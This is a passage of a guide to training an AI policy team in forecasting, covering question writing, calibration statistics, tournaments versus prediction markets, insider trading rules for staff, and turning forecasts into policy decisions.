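This is a modest commitment. Trained forecasters in the Good Judgment Project's final year spent that long in less than two months.

The baseline test comes first because a warning about overconfidence would harm a team that is already too cautious. The hour of instruction starts with trainees' own results. Most of the remaining time should go on comparison classes, the part of the Good Judgment Project's course most closely linked to accuracy. For each practice question about AI, trainees make one estimate from the long-run rate of change and another from the past year's rate.

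Each month, people record a probability and a short reason before they see anyone else's. The organiser then shows them the range of answers, and the people furthest apart explain their reasoning. Everyone can then revise their forecast. If the team keeps both the original and revised forecasts, it can check whether its discussions improve the forecasts or only make people agree.

The organiser also records an AI system's forecast for each question, and the forecast from a simple rule such as "nothing changes", but keeps both hidden until people have answered. If the team's median forecast is no more accurate than the AI system's after a year, the employer should probably use the system for routine questions and have people spend their time choosing questions and interpreting answers.

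The reviews should cover successes as well as failures, because people who examine only their misses will find fault with every one, even when they gave a sensible 30% chance to something that happened. For each bad miss, the team asks whether the central estimate was wrong or the range was too narrow.

In the final test, both groups forecast alone, without discussion or help from AI. The organiser should press everyone who started, including people who have lost interest, to finish, so that dropouts don't distort the comparison. The comparison measures the effect of the whole programme, so it can't separate the effects of the hour of instruction and the nine months of practice.

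### Writing the questions

A stranger with internet access should be able to settle a question without asking its author what it meant. Here is one about a benchmark that comes close:

*Between 1 February and 30 April 2027, will METR publish a 50% time horizon for an AI model that is at least twice the highest it had published by 31 January?*

A 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The forecasting question's rules should state that METR's central estimate determines the answer, that both results must come from the same set of tasks, and that the answer is "no" if METR publishes nothing.

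The question also takes some working out. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found in November 2026, it will grow by a factor of about 1.8 in three months. If it doubles every seven months, the factor is about 1.3. Both are below 2, but records jump when companies release new models, so a forecast near zero would be unwise. Forecasters must also consider how quickly METR tests new models, which is unrelated to how good the models are.

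A policy question can be just as clear:

*Between 1 February and 30 April 2027, will the UK government introduce a bill in Parliament with "artificial intelligence" in its title?*

The organiser will use Parliament's online list of bills to settle the question, leaving out bills from individual members. The wording could miss an important AI law with a title about data or online safety, but a question about "significant AI legislation" would leave the team arguing over what is significant. If the decision depends on what the law requires, the organiser can add a second question about a specific requirement.

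Now a bad question:

*Will AI companies be close to AGI by the end of 2027?*

Two people could agree about everything that happened in 2027 and still disagree about whether AI was close to AGI, because "close" has no agreed meaning and "AGI" has several. It is better to ask about developments that someone who expects AGI soon would expect to see first. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should reconsider their plans if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. These conditions make better questions than "close to AGI", but a question writer still has to decide how much human help to allow and who will measure the share of research that is automated.

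The first could become: *By 30 June 2027, will METR publish a 50% time horizon of at least 160 hours (four working weeks)?* However, METR may not have enough tasks that long, and the answer could then be "no" because nobody was able to measure the result.

Each month's four questions should cover different subjects, such as a benchmark result, a law, a company's revenue and the public's response to AI, because four benchmark questions could all depend on the same model release.

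### How much data the test needs

Suppose an analyst says "80%" many times, but only 60% of those events happen. The number of independent forecasts needed to detect the problem is roughly:

n = [(1.96 × √(c(1 − c)) + 0.84 × √(t(1 − t))) / (c − t)]²

Here c is the claimed rate and t is the true one. The 1.96 limits the risk of wrongly judging a well-calibrated analyst to be miscalibrated to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting real miscalibration (its power). With c at 0.8 and t at 0.6, the part in square brackets is about 6, so the analyst needs about 36 forecasts. If t is 0.7, the gap is half as big and the analyst needs about 137.

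The monthly questions would take years to provide this many. There are 36 a year, but only those to which the analyst gives a probability of about 80% or 20% count towards this test. If a quarter of them do, the analyst collects nine a year and needs four years to detect the larger error and 15 to detect the smaller one. Pooling all twenty people's answers helps less than it seems to, because all twenty forecasts about an event depend on the same outcome.

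The baseline test is much faster. With 100 statements, it can reliably detect a gap of about 12 percentage points between someone's average confidence and the share they get right. But it measures only quick judgements about facts.

Related questions reduce the evidence further. If the errors on 36 questions have an average correlation of 0.1, those questions provide only as much evidence as eight independent questions. At that correlation, the team can never get the equivalent of more than ten independent questions by adding more, because the limit is one divided by the correlation.

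Comparing the trained and untrained groups avoids part of this problem, because a surprising model release can hurt both groups' forecasts. But the comparison needs more people to detect a benefit the size of the one in the Good Judgment Project, which was roughly a quarter to a half of a standard deviation.

| True benefit of training | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.25 standard deviations | About 250 |
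| 0.5 standard deviations | About 64 |
| 0.9 standard deviations | About 20 |

*For 80% power at the 5% significance level.*

With twenty people in each group, a course that improved accuracy by half a standard deviation would produce a statistically significant result only about a third of the time, so cancelling it for lack of a significant result would probably be a mistake. Detecting that improvement reliably takes about 64 people in each group. Adjusting for people's accuracy before the course reduces this to about 37 if that accuracy correlates at 0.65 with their accuracy at the end, but the baseline test would have to include some real forecasts as well as statements. The better solution is for several organisations to run the same questions and combine their results. Four organisations, each with twenty people per group, would be enough to detect the improvement.

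### A tournament or a market?

A private tournament suits this team best. Everyone gets a score for every forecast, and the organiser needs only a spreadsheet.

| | Private tournament | Play-money market | Real-money market |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people learn | How accurate each forecast was | Whether they made a profit, partly through timing | The same |
| What twenty people need | A spreadsheet | An automated market maker | An automated market maker, money to fund it and legal advice |
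| Reward for influencing the outcome | A better place on the leaderboard | The same, plus any prizes | Cash |

The money itself would be a minor expense. With the automated market maker set as in the earlier example, the organiser could lose at most about $2,500 across all 36 questions combined. A play-money market is a reasonable addition in the first year, before anyone has a forecasting track record.

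Conflicts of interest are a stronger reason to avoid real money. Suppose traders are betting on whether the team will finish testing a model by 31 March, and the person running the tests has bought 200 "no" contracts at 30 cents each. That person makes a $140 profit if the tests run late. The tournament creates a weaker version of this temptation, because someone who gave a 10% chance of finishing on time gets a Brier score of 0.01 if the tests are late and 0.81 if they aren't. People who can decide an outcome should therefore give their estimates without being scored on them.

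Forecasting questions about the team's own work can be very useful. *Collaborative Intelligence* suggests that forecasts can bring out concerns that people hesitate to raise in front of their superiors. A junior researcher who won't tell the director that a deadline is unrealistic may anonymously give the team a 15% chance of meeting it.

Forecasts can also reveal confidential information. If the team's estimate that a model will launch this month jumps overnight from 40% to 95%, everyone who can see it can infer that someone has new information about the launch. Only people allowed to know about the launch should see such a forecast, and none of them should use it to bet elsewhere.

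### Betting on what you know at work

OpenAI has already fired an employee who, according to an internal message, "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes the original report in Wired, adds that 13 new accounts bet $309,486 before an OpenAI launch. In *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*, Drew reports that four accounts made over $13,000 in December 2025 by betting that OpenAI would release a model by the 13th. It released GPT-5.2 on the 11th. Well-timed bets like these are suspicious, but some people will guess a launch date correctly by luck.

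In the most serious case, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer in May 2026 with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that the engineer looked up confidential data with an internal tool, then risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket and made about $1.2 million. It is uncertain whether US law applies. The engineer lives in Switzerland, and Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach* notes that Polymarket's international platform doesn't allow Americans to trade, which could help the defence argue that the bets had little connection to US commerce.

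Government staff face similar risks. In October 2026 a Manhattan judge was considering whether a former special forces soldier had broken the law by betting on the removal of Venezuela's president. The soldier had helped plan the operation that captured the president (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*).

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these exchanges in the United States, says insider trading law covers them. Its enforcement director called the opposite view a "myth", according to Bloomberg Law's *CFTC Warns Against Insider Trading on Prediction Markets* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Prohibiting Senators from Prediction Market Participation* explains that the agency relies on Rule 180.1, which implements a general ban on deceptive trading. The Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed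 Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a rule the CFTC proposed in June 2026 on which contracts exchanges may list. Employers would still need their own rules on which contracts their staff may trade.

Semafor contacted more than 100 companies, law firms, banks and other businesses and found few had explicit rules about prediction markets. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading* (2026), advises employers in every industry to update their policies and to train contractors as well as employees.

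An employer can ban the misuse of confidential information, as OpenAI does, or ban bets on whole subjects. The US Department of Agriculture forbids its staff to trade contracts on any agricultural commodity or any programme it runs. In April 2026, the US Senate barred senators and their staff from all trading on prediction markets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators and Staff Banned From Trading on Prediction Markets* (2026).

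Banning bets on certain subjects suits an AI team better than banning the use of inside information, because the employer doesn't have to prove what someone knew when they placed a bet. The ban should cover bets on AI companies, models, test results and AI policy, as well as giving friends tips on these subjects. Staff who want to practise trading can still bet on football or the weather.

Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that Polymarket and Kalshi have courted people with inside information because their bets make prices more informative. This reasoning is partly right, and a policy analyst should take seriously a sudden jump in the price of a contract on a model launch. But insiders' profits come from other traders, who may leave if they keep losing to people who already know the answer.

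### From a probability to a decision

Suppose a government unit is deciding in January whether to prepare guidance for businesses in case a hacking tool based on AI becomes freely available by June. The guidance would take 30 days of staff time. If the tool appears, having the guidance ready would save 150 days of emergency work. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of the tool appearing is above a threshold:

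Threshold = cost of acting / loss avoided if the event happens = 30 / 150 = 20%

If the team's forecast is 30%, the unit should prepare, because spending 30 days on preparation would save an expected 45. Arguing over whether the forecast should be 30% or 60% is pointless, since the unit should prepare either way. It is worth arguing over 15% or 25%, because those forecasts lead to different decisions. Calibration also matters most when an error could change the decision. If events that the team calls 10% likely happen 25% of the time, the unit will decide not to prepare when it should.

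The unit should set the threshold before it sees the forecast, or people who dislike the answer will be tempted to change the cost estimates. It also has to decide how to count harm to businesses and the public, a question no forecaster can settle. Including that harm would lower the threshold. Sarma and colleagues note that two decision makers who accept the same forecast may reasonably choose differently. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* describes a 2026 conference panel at which the security expert Juliette Kayyem wanted prediction to take her "up to the point of decision", with a person responsible for what follows.

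#### Forecasting what a policy will change

The guidance would reduce the damage from the tool but wouldn't affect whether the tool appears. Other policies are meant to change what happens or when, so judging them requires two forecasts, one assuming the policy is adopted and one assuming it isn't.

In a recent example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project (December 2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that this would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks.

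An estimate like this helps a policymaker more than another forecast of when AGI will arrive, because it concerns something people can choose to do. Without it, people might assume that a six-week delay gives the world six more weeks. The small effect is plausible because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and the delay applies to only one company.

Nobody can score the estimate, however, because nobody will see what would have happened without the delay. Forecasters can make the estimate easier to check by publishing probabilities for the steps behind it, such as Anthropic starting training in January and any competitor announcing a similar delay by March.

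The median may also leave out much of the benefit. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by 2.5 days, and a 10% chance that other companies follow and the postponement is 60 days. The median is still 2.5 days, but the average is more than eight days. Someone deciding whether the expected benefit justifies the delay needs the average.

Anthropic said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, so the number of days gained measures only part of what it might achieve. An adviser to the company would also want to know the chance of a serious security failure with and without the delay. If six weeks of extra work cut that chance from 4% to 3%, the delay could be worthwhile even if it did not postpone dangerous capabilities.
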